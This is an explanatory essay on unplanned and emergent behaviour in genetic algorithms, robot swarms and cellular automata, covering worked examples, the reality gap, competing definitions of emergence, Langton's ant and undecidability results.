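# Unplanned behaviour from genetic algorithms, swarms and automata, and how to tell pleasant surprises from harmful ones

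## Genetic algorithms, swarms and automata: how each one works

Genetic algorithms, automata and swarms are computational systems that produce complicated behaviour by repeating simple steps many times. A genetic algorithm produces solutions to a problem by copying, varying and selecting candidates over many generations. An automaton is a machine that moves between a fixed set of states according to a table of rules. A swarm is a large group of simple agents, such as small robots or simulated birds, that act on local information without central control.

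Genetic algorithms, swarms and automata all do much more than their designers specify. The designer writes a scoring rule for a genetic algorithm, a table of transitions for an automaton, or rules for one member of a swarm. The rest of the behaviour appears only when the system runs, and it often differs from what the designer expected. Unplanned behaviour, meaning behaviour that the designer neither specified nor foresaw, can be an ingenious solution or a dangerous fault, and the same mechanisms produce both.

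### Genetic algorithms

Evolutionary search repeatedly copies candidate solutions, varies them at random and selects among them. Genetic algorithms are its best-known form. This process does not need DNA. A program can copy a data structure in memory, change parts of the copy at random and keep some of the results (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*). The program selects which results to keep using a fitness function, which automatically scores each candidate. For example, to evolve a stable gait for a legged robot, a researcher might score each controller by how far the robot walks before it falls.

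John Holland invented the genetic algorithm in the 1960s and set out its theory in a 1975 book. In the usual version, each candidate solution is a string of bits. Mitchell (1996) works through one generation in *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms*, using four eight-bit strings and defining a string's fitness as the number of ones in it.

| String | Bits | Fitness | Expected selections as a parent |
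|---|---|---|---|
| A | 00000110 | 2 | 0.67 |
| B | 11101110 | 6 | 2.00 |
| C | 00100000 | 1 | 0.33 |
| D | 00110100 | 3 | 1.00 |

The program then selects parents. The expected number of times a string becomes a parent is its fitness divided by the average fitness, which is 3 here. The program makes four random draws with these odds, as if spinning a roulette wheel on which B fills half the circle. In Mitchell's example, the draws pair B with D, and then B with C. String A is not drawn, although it is fitter than C. Four draws would miss A by chance nearly half the time.

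Next, each pair may exchange parts, which is crossover. It happens here with probability 0.7. B and D cross over after the first bit, so the first bit of each joins the last seven bits of the other, giving 10110100 and 01101110. B and C do not cross over and leave exact copies of themselves. Finally, mutation flips each bit with a small probability, here 0.001. Mitchell supposes that two bits flip. One flip turns 10110100 into 10110000, and the other turns the copy of B into 01101110. (At that rate a flip would really occur only about once in thirty generations of four such strings.)

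The new population is 10110000, 01101110, 00100000 and 01101110, with fitnesses 3, 5, 1 and 5. The average has risen from 3 to 3.5, even though the best string, B, has disappeared. The program scores these four strings and repeats the process, typically for 50 to 500 generations or more. Every step involves chance, so two runs that start from different random numbers will usually differ in detail.

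The best string in this example is obviously eight ones, but the best solution to a real problem is not known in advance. In Mitchell (1995), *Genetic Algorithms*, a robot has to get through a maze in at most 100 moves. Each move takes two bits, so a candidate is one of about 10<sup>60</sup> possible 200-bit strings. The fitness function measures only how close to the exit the robot ends up, so a direct path and a strange detour receive the same score if they finish on the same square.

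### Automata

A finite automaton, also called a finite-state machine, has a finite set of states and a rule that gives the next state for each state and input. One example is the robot controller in *Ant-inspired Walling Strategies for Scalable Swarm Separation* (2025). The controller is modelled on army ants, whose workers sometimes stand still and form walls. Two types of robot share a space, and every robot follows the same rule.

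| Current state | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Moving (wander at random) | Meets a robot of its own type | Moving, after steering away |
| Moving | Meets a robot of the other type | Walling |
| Walling (stand still, timer running) | Meets a moving robot of its own type | Walling, timer restarts |
| Walling | Timer runs out | Avoiding |
| Avoiding (steer away from the other type) | Other type still within a safe distance | Avoiding |
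| Avoiding | Other type beyond the safe distance | Moving |

If the timer's signal counts as an input, the state and the event together determine what a robot does next, so a reader can check one robot's program in a minute. But the length, shape and position of a wall depend on where the robots happen to meet, and no row gives them.

A probabilistic automaton has several possible next states, each with its own probability, instead of a single certain one. Michael Rabin introduced the idea in *Probabilistic automata* (1963). Suppose, with invented numbers, that a moving robot which meets the other type switches to Walling with probability 0.8 and keeps moving with probability 0.2. The probabilities multiply along a sequence of steps, so the chance that a robot keeps moving through three such encounters is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.008. That is unlikely for any one robot, but if a hundred robots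 each have three encounters and their choices are independent, the chance that at least one keeps moving through all three is better than even.

A cellular automaton is a grid of identical finite automata, or cells. Each cell updates from its own state and the states of its neighbours. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata* (2012), the cells change in parallel, at discrete time steps, and nothing acts at a distance. For example, take a single row of cells, each either 0 or 1. At each step, a cell becomes 1 if it and its two immediate neighbours contain an odd number of ones in total, and 0 otherwise. Cells beyond the edges count as 0.

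```
start      0 0 0 1 0 0 0
update 1   0 0 1 1 1 0 0
update 2   0 1 0 1 0 1 0
update 3   1 1 0 1 0 1 1
```

In the first update the third cell has the neighbourhood 0, 0, 1, which contains a single 1, so it becomes 1. The fourth cell has 0, 1, 0 and stays 1, and the fifth has 1, 0, 0 and becomes 1. Every other cell has three zeros and stays 0. All the cells change at the same time, based on the old row. If they changed one at a time from left to right, using the newest values, the first update would give 0010000 instead, so the timing of the updates is a design choice that affects the result.

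John von Neumann developed cellular automata from the late 1940s while working on machines that could reproduce themselves. The best-known example, John Conway's Game of Life, dates from 1970 and runs on a two-dimensional grid. The Linda Hall Library describes it as a simplification and refinement of von Neumann's scheme.

### Swarms

The members of a swarm are usually more complicated than the cells of a grid, and they move about, so their neighbours keep changing. The classic simulated swarm comes from computer animation. Scripting the path of every bird in a flock by hand is tedious and prone to error, so Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, programmed the individual bird instead and left the flock to form by itself. He called the simulated birds boids. Each boid follows three rules, to which Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, give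 their modern names:

- **Separation:** steer to avoid crowding nearby flockmates.
- **Alignment:** steer toward the average heading of nearby flockmates. (In Reynolds's original, boids match speed as well.)
- **Cohesion:** steer toward the average position of nearby flockmates.

The flock has no leader, and each boid responds only to its neighbours. In an earlier version, every boid was drawn toward the centre of the whole flock, so a widely scattered flock converged on that point all at once. Responding only to neighbours also lets a flock divide around an obstacle, although dividing is not part of any of the three rules.

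Each rule produces a request to accelerate in some direction, and these requests can conflict. Reynolds ranked them, with collision avoidance first, and added them in order until they reached the boid's maximum acceleration. Averaging the requests worked "pretty well" in ordinary flight, but near an obstacle, a request to swerve left and a request to swerve right could largely cancel out, and the boid would fly on, perhaps into the obstacle.

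Ants coordinate by leaving chemical trails. An ant that has found food lays a trail on its way home, and other ants tend to follow the stronger trails and add to them. The chemical evaporates, so trails tend to stay stronger on short routes, which ants complete more often. In the early 1990s, Marco Dorigo turned this process into an optimisation method in which simulated ants mark good routes through a problem. In *Complex systems theory and evolution*, Mitchell and Newman (2001) count ant foraging among the "emergent" behaviours, which are hard to predict from knowledge of the individual members alone.

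### Finding the behaviour by running the system

In these methods, the designer supplies a scoring function or some local rules, then runs the system to find out what it does. Reynolds at first enjoyed the "many unexpected, pleasant surprises" this produced, but he also wrote of "unexpected annoyances" that appeared as deadlines approached.

Lehman and colleagues cite a well-known result of theoretical computer science that, for many programs, nobody can predict the outcome without running them. That result does not strictly cover a small finite automaton, whose states a person can list, but groups of automata are still hard to predict in practice because their states can combine in so many ways. Twenty robots with three states each have about 3.5 billion joint states, even before counting their positions.

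These methods can be combined. In work published in 1966, Lawrence Fogel, Alvin Owens and Michael Walsh evolved finite-state machines by randomly changing their transition diagrams and keeping the fittest machines. Swarm engineers now use automatic search to design the controller that every robot in a group will run. The engineer scores the whole group and the search adjusts the rules each robot follows, so nobody writes the swarm's behaviour or the exact rules that produce it.

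*AutoMoDe* (Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues, 2012) describes a system of this kind built for the e-puck, a small wheeled robot. The program assembles a probabilistic finite automaton from twelve ready-made modules. Six are behaviours, such as exploring, stopping or moving toward a light, and six are conditions for switching between behaviours, such as the number of neighbours or the colour of the floor. In one task the robots had to gather on either of two marked areas, and the score was the fraction of all the robots that were in the larger group.

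The original AutoMoDe's optimiser tested candidates against one another and discarded those that performed worse, but it did not use evolution. A later version, AutoMoDe-Pomodoro (2022, cited in *Automatically designing robot swarms in environments populated by other robots*, 2024), does. Other researchers evolve neural networks for the same purpose. *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design* (2026) describes this as one of the earliest and most studied techniques for designing swarm controllers automatically, and applies it to robots that navigate by camera.

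### Simulation and the reality gap

A search may need many thousands of trials, and physical robots are slow, expensive and breakable. Engineers therefore run most trials in simulation and then transfer the result to hardware. The difference between a robot's behaviour in simulation and in the physical world is called the reality gap.

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, use the term more narrowly, for the mismatch between the two environments, and measure its effect on a given controller π separately, as a performance gap:

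G(π) = |J<sub>sim</sub>(π) − J<sub>real</sub>(π)|

Here J is the controller's expected score in simulation or in reality. No simulator is perfect. Most, for instance, leave out the battery, whose voltage drops under load, so a real motor may deliver less force than the simulated one. A search makes such errors more serious because it favours controllers that score well, and a controller can do so "simply by abusing modeling inaccuracies". Aljalbout and colleagues warn that transferring such a controller to a real robot can endanger the robot and the people near it.

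Controllers developed in simulation can work on real robots even when the two environments differ. In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey evolved controllers for the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than six centimetres across, to avoid obstacles or seek light. They ran the simulation with no random noise, the amount they had measured on the real robot, and twice that amount. With the measured amount, simulated and real behaviour matched very well. They judged the match by eye, and cautioned that the Khepera was probably far easier to simulate than many other robots. The range of successes has since widened considerably. Aljalbout and colleagues report that drone controllers trained with the help of simulation have beaten human champions at racing. They conclude that a simulator need not be exact so long as the controller tolerates the differences.

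The form of the controller seems to matter too. Francesca, in a thesis on AutoMoDe, argues that evolved neural networks often transfer badly because they are flexible enough to fit the peculiarities of the simulator as well as the task. A state machine built from a few fixed modules is less able to do so, and AutoMoDe's machines outperformed the evolved networks used for comparison. To test whether AutoMoDe just had a better optimiser, Francesca and colleagues also used that optimiser to train neural networks. These networks never did better than the evolved ones, which counts against that explanation, although the tests on real robots covered only half of the controllers and a single computing budget.

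The score itself can also fail to match reality. *Physical AI* (2026), a work on robot learning, lists this as a separate part of the gap between simulation and reality, and describes trials that count as successes in simulation but fail on the physical robot. A better model of friction or batteries will not correct this error. The engineer has to compare the simulator's test for success with what physically happens, and then rewrite the score.

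## What it means for behaviour to be unplanned, surprising or emergent

Researchers often call the behaviour of a swarm or an evolved program "emergent", "surprising" or "unexpected" as if these words meant the same thing. The words can mean that the designer did not specify the behaviour in any rule, table or score, or that somebody did not expect it. They can also mean that a person who knows all the rules still cannot readily explain how they produce the behaviour.

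Behaviour can be unplanned, surprising or emergent without being all three. Ronald and colleagues begin with a bank's accounting program that starts to misbehave. Nobody specified or expected the fault, but a programmer with a debugger can usually explain it. In genetic programming, which is evolutionary search over computer programs, the evolved programs tend to fill up with useless code, known as bloat. Sipper (2013), in *Commentary on "Genetic Programming and Emergence"*, lists bloat among the results that evolution produces although nobody selects for them. But experienced practitioners expect it.

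The bank's fault therefore counts as unplanned behaviour, but bloat no longer does, at least for a designer who has seen it before. Behaviour can also be emergent without being unplanned. In *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots to forage, squeeze a formation through a narrow passage, and carry out search and rescue, then checked the main patterns on real e-puck robots. They call all of these behaviours emergent, although they chose the tasks and trained the robots to perform them.

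### The emergence test

Ronald and colleagues proposed a test for emergence in 1999. They worked in artificial life, the study of lifelike behaviour in computers, robots and other man-made systems, and they complained that colleagues stuck the label on anything striking and then sometimes stopped looking for the cause. Their model was the Turing test, which replaces a definition of intelligence with the verdict of a human questioner. The emergence test involves a designer and an observer, who may be the same person, and it has three conditions:

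- Design: the designer builds the system by describing local interactions between its components, in a language L<sub>1</sub>.
- Observation: the observer knows the design fully, but describes the behaviour of the whole running system in a language L<sub>2</sub>.
- Surprise: L<sub>1</sub> and L<sub>2</sub> are different languages, and the causal link between the programmed interactions and the observed behaviour is not obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised.

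The test is stricter than it first appears because the observer must know the design. A visitor who is surprised by a flock of boids without having read the three rules does not count. A moment's astonishment is not enough either, since people are easily surprised. The test depends on how much effort the observer needs to connect the two descriptions, and whether the surprise remains afterwards.

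Ronald and colleagues applied the test to four systems, acting as the observers themselves.

| System | What the designer wrote (L<sub>1</sub>) | What the observer describes (L<sub>2</sub>) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated wasps | A lookup table that matches local arrangements of bricks to building actions | The architecture of a whole nest | Emergent |
| Langton's ant | Rules for moving, turning and repainting one cell at a time | A "highway" that repeats indefinitely | Emergent |
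| Boids | Separation, alignment and cohesion | A flock that parts around an obstacle and reunites | Emergent in 1987, but no longer |
| Wall-following robot | Avoid obstacles; seek walls | Travel alongside a wall | Not emergent |

The roboticist Luc Steels had earlier called the robot's wall-following emergent. For Steels, a behaviour is emergent if describing it takes new categories that are not needed to describe the components. Wall-following qualifies because it means keeping an equal distance from the wall, which neither of the robot's two control systems senses or uses. Ronald and colleagues agree that the behaviour and the components are described in different languages, but they reject the label because anyone who knows that the robot both seeks walls and avoids obstacles can easily work out that it will follow a wall.

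Their verdict on the boids shows a weakness in the surprise condition. They say flocking no longer counts as emergent because its wide use in computer graphics has removed the surprise, so the diagnosis depends on how sophisticated the observer is. But someone can be familiar with a behaviour without being able to explain it. An animator who has used boids for ten years fully expects the flock to part around a pillar, and may still be unable to say how three rules about neighbours bring this about. The flock fails the test if surprise means what the animator feels, but passes if it means that the causal link isn't obvious.

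### Three grades of surprise

Two of the test's inventors, Ronald and Sipper, later dealt with this by grading surprise. *Surprise versus unsurprise* (2001) distinguishes unsurprise, which is no surprise; unsurprising surprise, which stays within well-defined bounds; and surprising surprise, which leaves the observer "totally and utterly taken aback". The paper explains the grades with thought experiments about an imaginary engineer, so the figures in them are not measurements.

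In the mail-cart scenario, an engineer must automate mail delivery in an office building with carts that follow lines painted on the floor. The client's wishes are in L<sub>2</sub>: the cart should visit certain areas on each round, avoid getting stuck and leave people room to walk. The engineer translates them into L<sub>1</sub>, as a layout of painted lines. The engineer can use geometry and experience with such carts to predict how they will behave on each layout, so the result should be unsurprise.

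The client is impressed and asks for a seemingly similar machine, a robot to clear litter from the research department at night. This time the engineer evolves the controller. In tests the robot clears 72% of the litter it finds, and the client is ready to buy it. But the engineer cannot fully explain the robot's strange paths across the floor in terms of sensors, motors and control rules. If the client changes the building or the disposal policy, the engineer can only evolve the robot again.

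This is unsurprising surprise, because the engineer expected evolution to produce a working robot by some obscure route, and it did. Ronald and Sipper compare it to planning one's own surprise birthday party. The gap in understanding arises because the engineer usually writes the fitness function in L<sub>2</sub>, as a score for litter cleared, and the search then finds the L<sub>1</sub> details. The engineer never has to make the translation that the mail cart required. The surprise also has bounds, since this engineer was prepared for odd paths but not for a robot that also cleared the papers off the desks.

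*Engineering, Emergent Engineering, and Artificial Life* (2000), an earlier version of Ronald and Sipper's argument, illustrates surprising surprise with another invented story. A town hall installs a neural network to recognise known troublemakers at the entrance. It recognises 98.5% of faces in the laboratory but 2.3% on its first day at the door. The engineer traces the failure to a change in lighting, but cannot say what the change did inside the network. Ronald and Sipper conclude that in engineering, surprising surprise is "almost invariably a nasty surprise". They later used the emergence test to argue for stricter testing of products.

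Ronald and Sipper offer no count of cases to support "almost invariably", and one of their own examples is evidence against it. Pablo Funes and Jordan Pollack used evolution to produce a bridge design with no recognisable pillars, arches or cables. Ronald and Sipper would not care to walk across it, yet they describe it as structurally stable, so their unease shows only that the design is unfamiliar.

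### Weak emergence

The philosopher Mark Bedau wanted a definition that did not depend on anyone's feelings. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, considers a system S made of small parts, with a rule D for how the states of the parts change. A large-scale state P of the system is weakly emergent if and only if

P can be derived from D and S's external conditions, but only by simulation.

The external conditions are the starting state and anything that enters from outside, including the results of any chance events. Simulating the system means applying D step by step and seeing whether P occurs. The word "only" matters because any system of this kind can be simulated, but some also have a shortcut, such as a formula that gives the state at step 1,000 without working through the 999 steps before it.

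Two cellular automata in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 2002) show the difference. In "Spreading Life", a cell becomes alive if at least one of its eight neighbours is alive, and then stays alive. A single live cell grows into a square that holds (2t + 1)² live cells after t steps. The formula gives 4,870,849 live cells after 1,103 steps, without any need to run the automaton. In Conway's Game of Life, a dead cell becomes alive if exactly three neighbours are alive, and a live cell survives if two or three are. Bedau asks whether a five-cell pattern called the R pentomino grows for ever under these rules. It throws off debris and moving fragments for a long time, then stops growing after 1,103 steps. As far as anyone knew, the only way to learn this was to run the automaton.

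Surprise and weak emergence can each occur without the other. For example, suppose the odd-number rule from the earlier one-row automaton starts with a single 1 on a row without edges. After 1,023 updates the row contains 1,365 ones. After one more update it contains only three, at the starting cell and the cells 1,024 places to either side. Most people who know the rule would not expect this, but it can be worked out without running every update. Over two updates, a cell one place away contributes twice, which cancels out because only odd and even matter, while the cell itself contributes three times, which leaves one. Two updates therefore have the same effect as a single update that uses neighbours two places away. Repeating this doubling ten times gives the state after 1,024 updates. Because this short cut exists, the result is surprising but not weakly emergent on Bedau's definition.

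The reverse happens in an automaton that Bedau calls 2-2 Life, where a cell is born or survives only if it has exactly two live neighbours. Almost any starting pattern spreads as a chaotic "slime". After a few runs an observer confidently expects the slime, but must still simulate the automaton to learn exactly which cells will be alive. The slime is still weakly emergent, because the observer learned to expect it by watching earlier runs and did not derive it from the rule.

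Bedau's definition is hard to apply because, as Bedau acknowledges, there is usually no proof that a short cut does not exist. Conway proved that Life patterns can form a universal computer, so no single procedure can decide for every starting pattern whether it will eventually settle down. But this does not prove that the R pentomino in particular needs simulation. Bedau replies that claims of weak emergence can rest on empirical evidence, as most scientific claims do. That is reasonable, but it means that an engineer who calls a swarm's behaviour weakly emergent is usually reporting that nobody has found a short cut.

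The definition is also broad. Bedau accepts that a knife's capacity to slice bread may be weakly emergent from its molecules, and describes weak emergence as "the rule rather than the exception". Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, would narrow it by requiring that the large-scale states also be compressible, meaning that a description much shorter than a full list of the details can capture them. A flock would then qualify more easily than a screen of random-looking static, even if both need simulation. Other writers use the term for something closer to surprise. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a phenomenon weakly emergent if truths about it are "unexpected" given the principles that govern the lower level.

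### Whether the label describes the system or the observer

Vega and Nowzari (2025), in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, argue that emergence is ultimately subjective, and that the label depends on what the observer sees and knows. Their main example is six objects that move round a circle at equal distances from one another. An observer has a complete record of their positions and nothing else. Vega and Nowzari describe four mechanisms that would fit the record:

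- The objects are parts of one rigid body, like the ducks on a merry-go-round. There is no emergence.
- Outside forces carry six separate objects round, and the objects do not affect one another. Vega and Nowzari call this nominal emergence.
- Each object is a robot with a one-bit sensor. It turns one way when it sees another robot and the opposite way when it does not. This is weak emergence.
- Each robot runs a controller that an engineer designed to produce a circle with even spacing around a target. They class this as weak emergence too, but do not count the group as a swarm, because the robots act with the circle as their aim.

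The example shows that positions alone are not enough to determine how a behaviour arises, but it gives less support to the claim that emergence is subjective. The four systems differ regardless of who is watching, so an observer who takes the rigid body for a swarm is mistaken. Vega and Nowzari's own formal definitions depend on whether one agent's motion responds to the others, which opening up the robots would reveal.

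A better argument for observer-dependence is that even the number of agents depends on where an observer looks and how closely. A closer view may show that one object is really many, and a wider view may show that many objects belong to one. Bedau similarly accepts that weak emergence is relative to a choice of small-scale and large-scale descriptions, but holds that once this choice is fixed, whether a behaviour is emergent no longer depends on the observer. The two positions are therefore closer than they sound. They also use "weak" differently, since Vega and Nowzari require feedback between agents and Bedau requires that there be no short cut to deriving the behaviour. If a mathematician can derive the circle directly from the engineer's controller, it is weakly emergent for Vega and Nowzari but not for Bedau.

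The main objection to any definition based on surprise is that surprise measures only ignorance. Vega and Nowzari quote the complexity researcher Carlos Gershenson, who points out that emergence would then shrink as people came to understand the mechanism. The objection is largely correct about the emergence test, and Ronald and colleagues accept its consequence when they stop calling flocking emergent, even though the flock did not change between 1987 and 1999.

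Surprise is useful because it shows where an engineer's predictions about a machine have failed. But it depends on the engineer as well as the machine. Two engineers can report different amounts of surprise at the same robot, and their surprise can fade as they get used to the robot, even if its behaviour stays the same.

Bedau answers the charge of ignorance by distinguishing not knowing a mechanism from not having worked out its consequences. In Life, an observer who knows the rule and the starting pattern completely still has to simulate what follows. Even an imaginary calculator of unlimited speed would have to go through the same steps. If a new Newton found a short cut, this would change which behaviours people think are weakly emergent, but not which ones are. Bedau (2008), in *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?*, returns to the charge and locates weak emergence in the system's complicated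 causal structure. The reply works for the definition, but people can apply the definition only with the short cuts they know of, so their judgements about what is weakly emergent still depend partly on their knowledge.

### Lovelace's claim and Turing's reply

The question of whether a machine can do more than its designer put into it is older than electronic computers. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

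In 1950, Alan Turing restated the claim more directly, as the claim that a machine can never take people by surprise, and replied that machines surprised him very often, usually because he had calculated their behaviour hastily or not at all. He thought the claim rested on a mistaken assumption, that anyone who learns a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it, and that philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to this mistake. The automaton that drops from 1,365 ones to three is a counterexample, because its whole rule fits in a sentence but learning the rule doesn't make the drop immediately obvious.

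Turing's reply refutes the claim that machines cannot surprise us, but it is less clear that it answers Lovelace's claim that they cannot originate anything. *What got lost in translation*, a commentary on the University of Birmingham's website, calls the move from originating to surprising peculiar. A shuffled pack of cards can surprise a player without originating anything, and a machine could originate a design that its owner had half expected. Turing foresaw part of this complaint, and predicted that critics would attribute his surprise to a creative act of his own mind.

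A stronger answer to Lovelace comes from Turing's discussion of learning machines, where he proposed starting with a simple "child machine" and improving it by experiment. He compared changes to the machine with mutation, and the experimenter's judgement with natural selection. An engineer who uses evolutionary search knows how to order the computer to copy, vary and select, but not how to order it to build the particular controller that results. Lovelace's sentence is therefore true of the procedure but not of the controller it produces. Whether the controller counts as the machine's own creation is a separate question, which the engineer's surprise cannot settle.

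### Hindsight bias

Turing also noticed that he had usually forgotten his faulty assumptions by the time the experiment was over. This is a serious problem for any judgement based on surprise. People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. In experiments that Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people read about an unfamiliar historical conflict and estimated how likely each of several outcomes had been. Those he told that a particular outcome had occurred rated it as more likely than those who did not know the result, even when he asked them to ignore what they knew.

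Ronald and colleagues judged that an observer could readily deduce the robot's wall-following from its two simpler behaviours, but they already knew that it followed walls, so their judgement is open to doubt. They do not report asking anyone who knew only the two behaviours to predict what the robot would do. Such a person might have predicted that it would get stuck, repeatedly approaching the wall and backing away.

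Because of this bias, a designer whose search found a clever solution may later remember having intended it, and an investigator who knows about an accident may conclude that the designer should have foreseen it. But researchers may also be tempted to exaggerate their surprise, because, as Ronald and colleagues observe, the emergence label attracts attention.

As a remedy, they suggest writing down what one expects before diagnosing emergence, and they propose "Design (Expectations), Observation, Surprise" as a new form of the test. For the litter robot, the engineer might record before the first trial that it will clear between half and nine-tenths of the litter, stay inside the room and touch nothing above floor level. A colleague who has read the design but seen no trials could make a separate list. If the robot then clears the desks, it has broken a written expectation. If it instead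 blocks a fire exit with the cans it has collected, and neither list mentions exits, it has broken no written expectation, because nobody had thought about exits.

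## Automata: simple rules, unforeseen results and unintended states

An automaton can depart from its engineer's written expectations for two reasons. Its rules may produce, after thousands of correct steps, a result that the engineer could not foresee. Or the running machine may have states missing from the engineer's table, usually because of a programming mistake. Running the system for longer helps reveal unforeseen results, up to a point. Unintended states need a different kind of test, because ordinary use may never reach them.

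### Langton's ant

Christopher Langton introduced his ant in 1986, and Ronald and colleagues later counted its "highway" as emergent. The ant stands on one cell of an endless square grid and faces in one of four directions. Every cell is white or black, and two rules govern each step:

- On a white cell, the ant turns right, paints the cell black and moves forward one cell.
- On a black cell, it turns left, paints the cell white and moves forward one cell.

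On an all-white grid, the ant turns right four times, painting a two-by-two block of cells black and returning to its starting cell. That cell is now black, so the ant turns left and walks out of the block. *How Long Can the Escaping Ant Be Confined?* (Etse, 2026) describes what follows. The path shows rotational symmetry for about 500 steps, then looks erratic until about step 10,000, when the ant abruptly settles into a 104-step cycle. Each cycle moves it two cells across and two cells up or down, so it leaves along a diagonal and builds a regular band, called the highway, behind it.

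Neither rule includes a diagonal or the number 104. According to *Explaining Emergence* (2023), a mathematician who had never seen the ant run would have to simulate it to find its long-run path.

Simulation can show that the ant will keep building the highway forever on an all-white grid. Once its surroundings have repeated after 104 steps, shifted along the diagonal, and only white cells lie ahead, the next 104 steps must repeat too. For other starting patterns, *Complexity of Langton's Ant* states the highway conjecture, which is that the ant eventually builds the highway if all but finitely many cells start in the same colour. Every simulation so far agrees with the conjecture, but as of June 2026, when Etse wrote, nobody had proved it. For small starting patterns within three cells of the ant, *Ants on the highway* (2024) reports that the disordered phase mostly lasts between 1,000 and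 100,000 steps. The conjecture's restriction to finite patterns matters, since a character in Scientific American's *Mathematical Recreations* (1994) suggests that the ant could follow an infinite line of black squares forever.

Mathematicians have proved the weaker result that the ant cannot stay in a finite region for ever. The ant makes a quarter turn at every step, so it alternates between horizontal and vertical moves. It also alternates between the dark and light squares of an imaginary chessboard laid over the grid. It therefore enters any given cell either always horizontally or always vertically.

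Suppose the ant stays in a finite region. It must visit some cells infinitely often, and after a while it visits only those. Take the rightmost cell in the top row of these cells. The ant no longer visits the cells directly above and to the right of this corner. If it enters the corner horizontally, it must come from the left and leave downward, which is a right turn on every visit. If it enters vertically, it must come from below and leave to the left, which is a left turn on every visit. But each visit changes the cell's colour, so the turns must alternate. This is a contradiction, so the ant must eventually leave any finite region. Etse credits the general result about corners to Troubetzkoy.

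This proof doesn't limit how long the ant can stay in a bounded region, but Etse gives a limit. Inside a connected region of d cells, the same colouring never occurs twice before the ant leaves, so the ant can take at most 2<sup>d</sup> steps there. For a square of n by n cells, Etse lowers the limit to (n + 1)!, which is 3,628,800 steps for a nine-by-nine square. None of these results implies a highway, because an ant that wandered further and further out without ever settling into a repeating pattern would satisfy them all.

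Ants with similar rules do not always build a highway. In a generalised ant, each cell cycles through several colours, and a string of letters gives the turn for each colour. The ant LLRRRL turns left on the first two colours, right on the next three and left on the last. *Sideways on the highways* (Lutfalla, 2025) presents this ant and another, LLRLRLL, which both build highways from some finite patterns but not from others. A proof of the conjecture would have to use some property of Langton's ant that these two ants lack.

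### Life, Rule 110 and undecidable questions

The ant's disordered phase may look unpredictable only because nobody has found the right formula. Mathematicians have proved that some other automata can act as computers, which means that no general method can predict their behaviour.

In Conway's Game of Life, a five-cell pattern called the glider reappears every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. Another pattern, the glider gun, emits a new glider every 30 steps. A stream of gliders can carry data, with a glider for 1 and a gap for 0. A designer can reverse every bit by aiming a gun's unbroken stream across the data stream, timed so that two gliders destroy each other when they meet. Each data glider removes one glider from the gun's stream, and each gap lets one through. Other collisions provide the remaining logic gates and a memory. These parts are enough to build Conway's universal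 computer, which can run any computer program if it has enough space and time.

Rule 110 is simpler still. It works on a single row of cells, each 0 or 1. A cell becomes 1 if it or its right-hand neighbour is 1, unless it and both its neighbours are 1.

| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value of the cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

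The lower row, read as a binary number, is 110. In a proof published in 2004, Matthew Cook showed that this automaton is universal too. On a suitable repeating background, small disturbances travel along the row and change one another when they collide. Cook arranged them to imitate a simple procedure that works on a string of symbols. At each step, the procedure deletes the string's first symbol and, if that symbol was a 1, appends the current item from a fixed, repeating list. Such a procedure can imitate any computer.

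The automaton that drops from 1,365 ones to three also has an eight-entry table, but a shortcut can skip 1,024 of its updates at once. The length of a rule is therefore a poor guide to how hard its consequences are to predict.

Universality matters here because of a proof that Turing published in 1936. In modern terms, suppose that a program P could always determine whether a program eventually stops on a given input. A programmer could then write a program D that reads a program's text and uses P to check whether that program stops when given its own text as input. D is written to run for ever if P's answer is yes and to stop if the answer is no. When D is given its own text, it therefore runs for ever if P's answer is that it will stop, and stops if P's answer is that it won't. P is wrong in both cases, so P cannot exist.

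A designer can build a Game of Life pattern that runs a chosen program and sends a glider to one particular cell only if the program stops. A method that could tell, for every starting pattern, whether a given cell ever comes alive could therefore also tell whether any given program stops. No method can do that for every program, so the question about the cell is undecidable, meaning that no procedure answers it correctly in every case.

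If the cell ever comes alive, a long enough simulation will show it, but a simulation in which the cell is still dead after a billion steps does not prove that it will stay dead. Although the problem is undecidable in general, many individual patterns are easy to predict. For example, a single live cell on an empty board dies at the first step, and the board stays empty.

Researchers meet this difficulty in particular cases when they try to find out which very small computing machines ever stop. *At the Limits of Computability* (2026) reports that longer simulations give diminishing returns, because the blocks of symbols on the machine's tape grow and each further event of interest takes more steps to appear. In its system, a language model instead proposes a rule for these large-scale events and tests it on tape contents that it chooses, including some that the machine might never reach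 in an ordinary run. If somebody then proves the rule, it is the kind of short cut that Bedau's definition excludes.

Langton's ant is universal as well. Etse describes how Gajardo, Moreira and Goles built logic gates out of the colours on the grid, with the ant's path as the signal, and so showed that some questions about the path are undecidable. If the highway conjecture is true, as *Complexity of Langton's Ant* points out, anyone can answer a question about a finite starting pattern by running the ant until the highway appears. The conjecture can therefore be true only if the undecidable questions all concern patterns with infinitely many cells of each colour. In Life, some questions about finite patterns are also undecidable.

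### Why a single finite automaton is easier to predict

A single finite automaton that receives no input has a predictable future. If it has n states, it must return to a state it has already been in within n steps. Each state has only one next state, so the automaton repeats the same cycle from then on.

A person can find every state an automaton can reach, even when its inputs allow many different paths. They mark the starting state, then mark every state that a single input leads to from a marked one, and repeat this second step until a round adds nothing new. With n states, at most n − 1 rounds can add a state. For the walling robot, which starts in Moving, the first round adds Walling and the second adds Avoiding.

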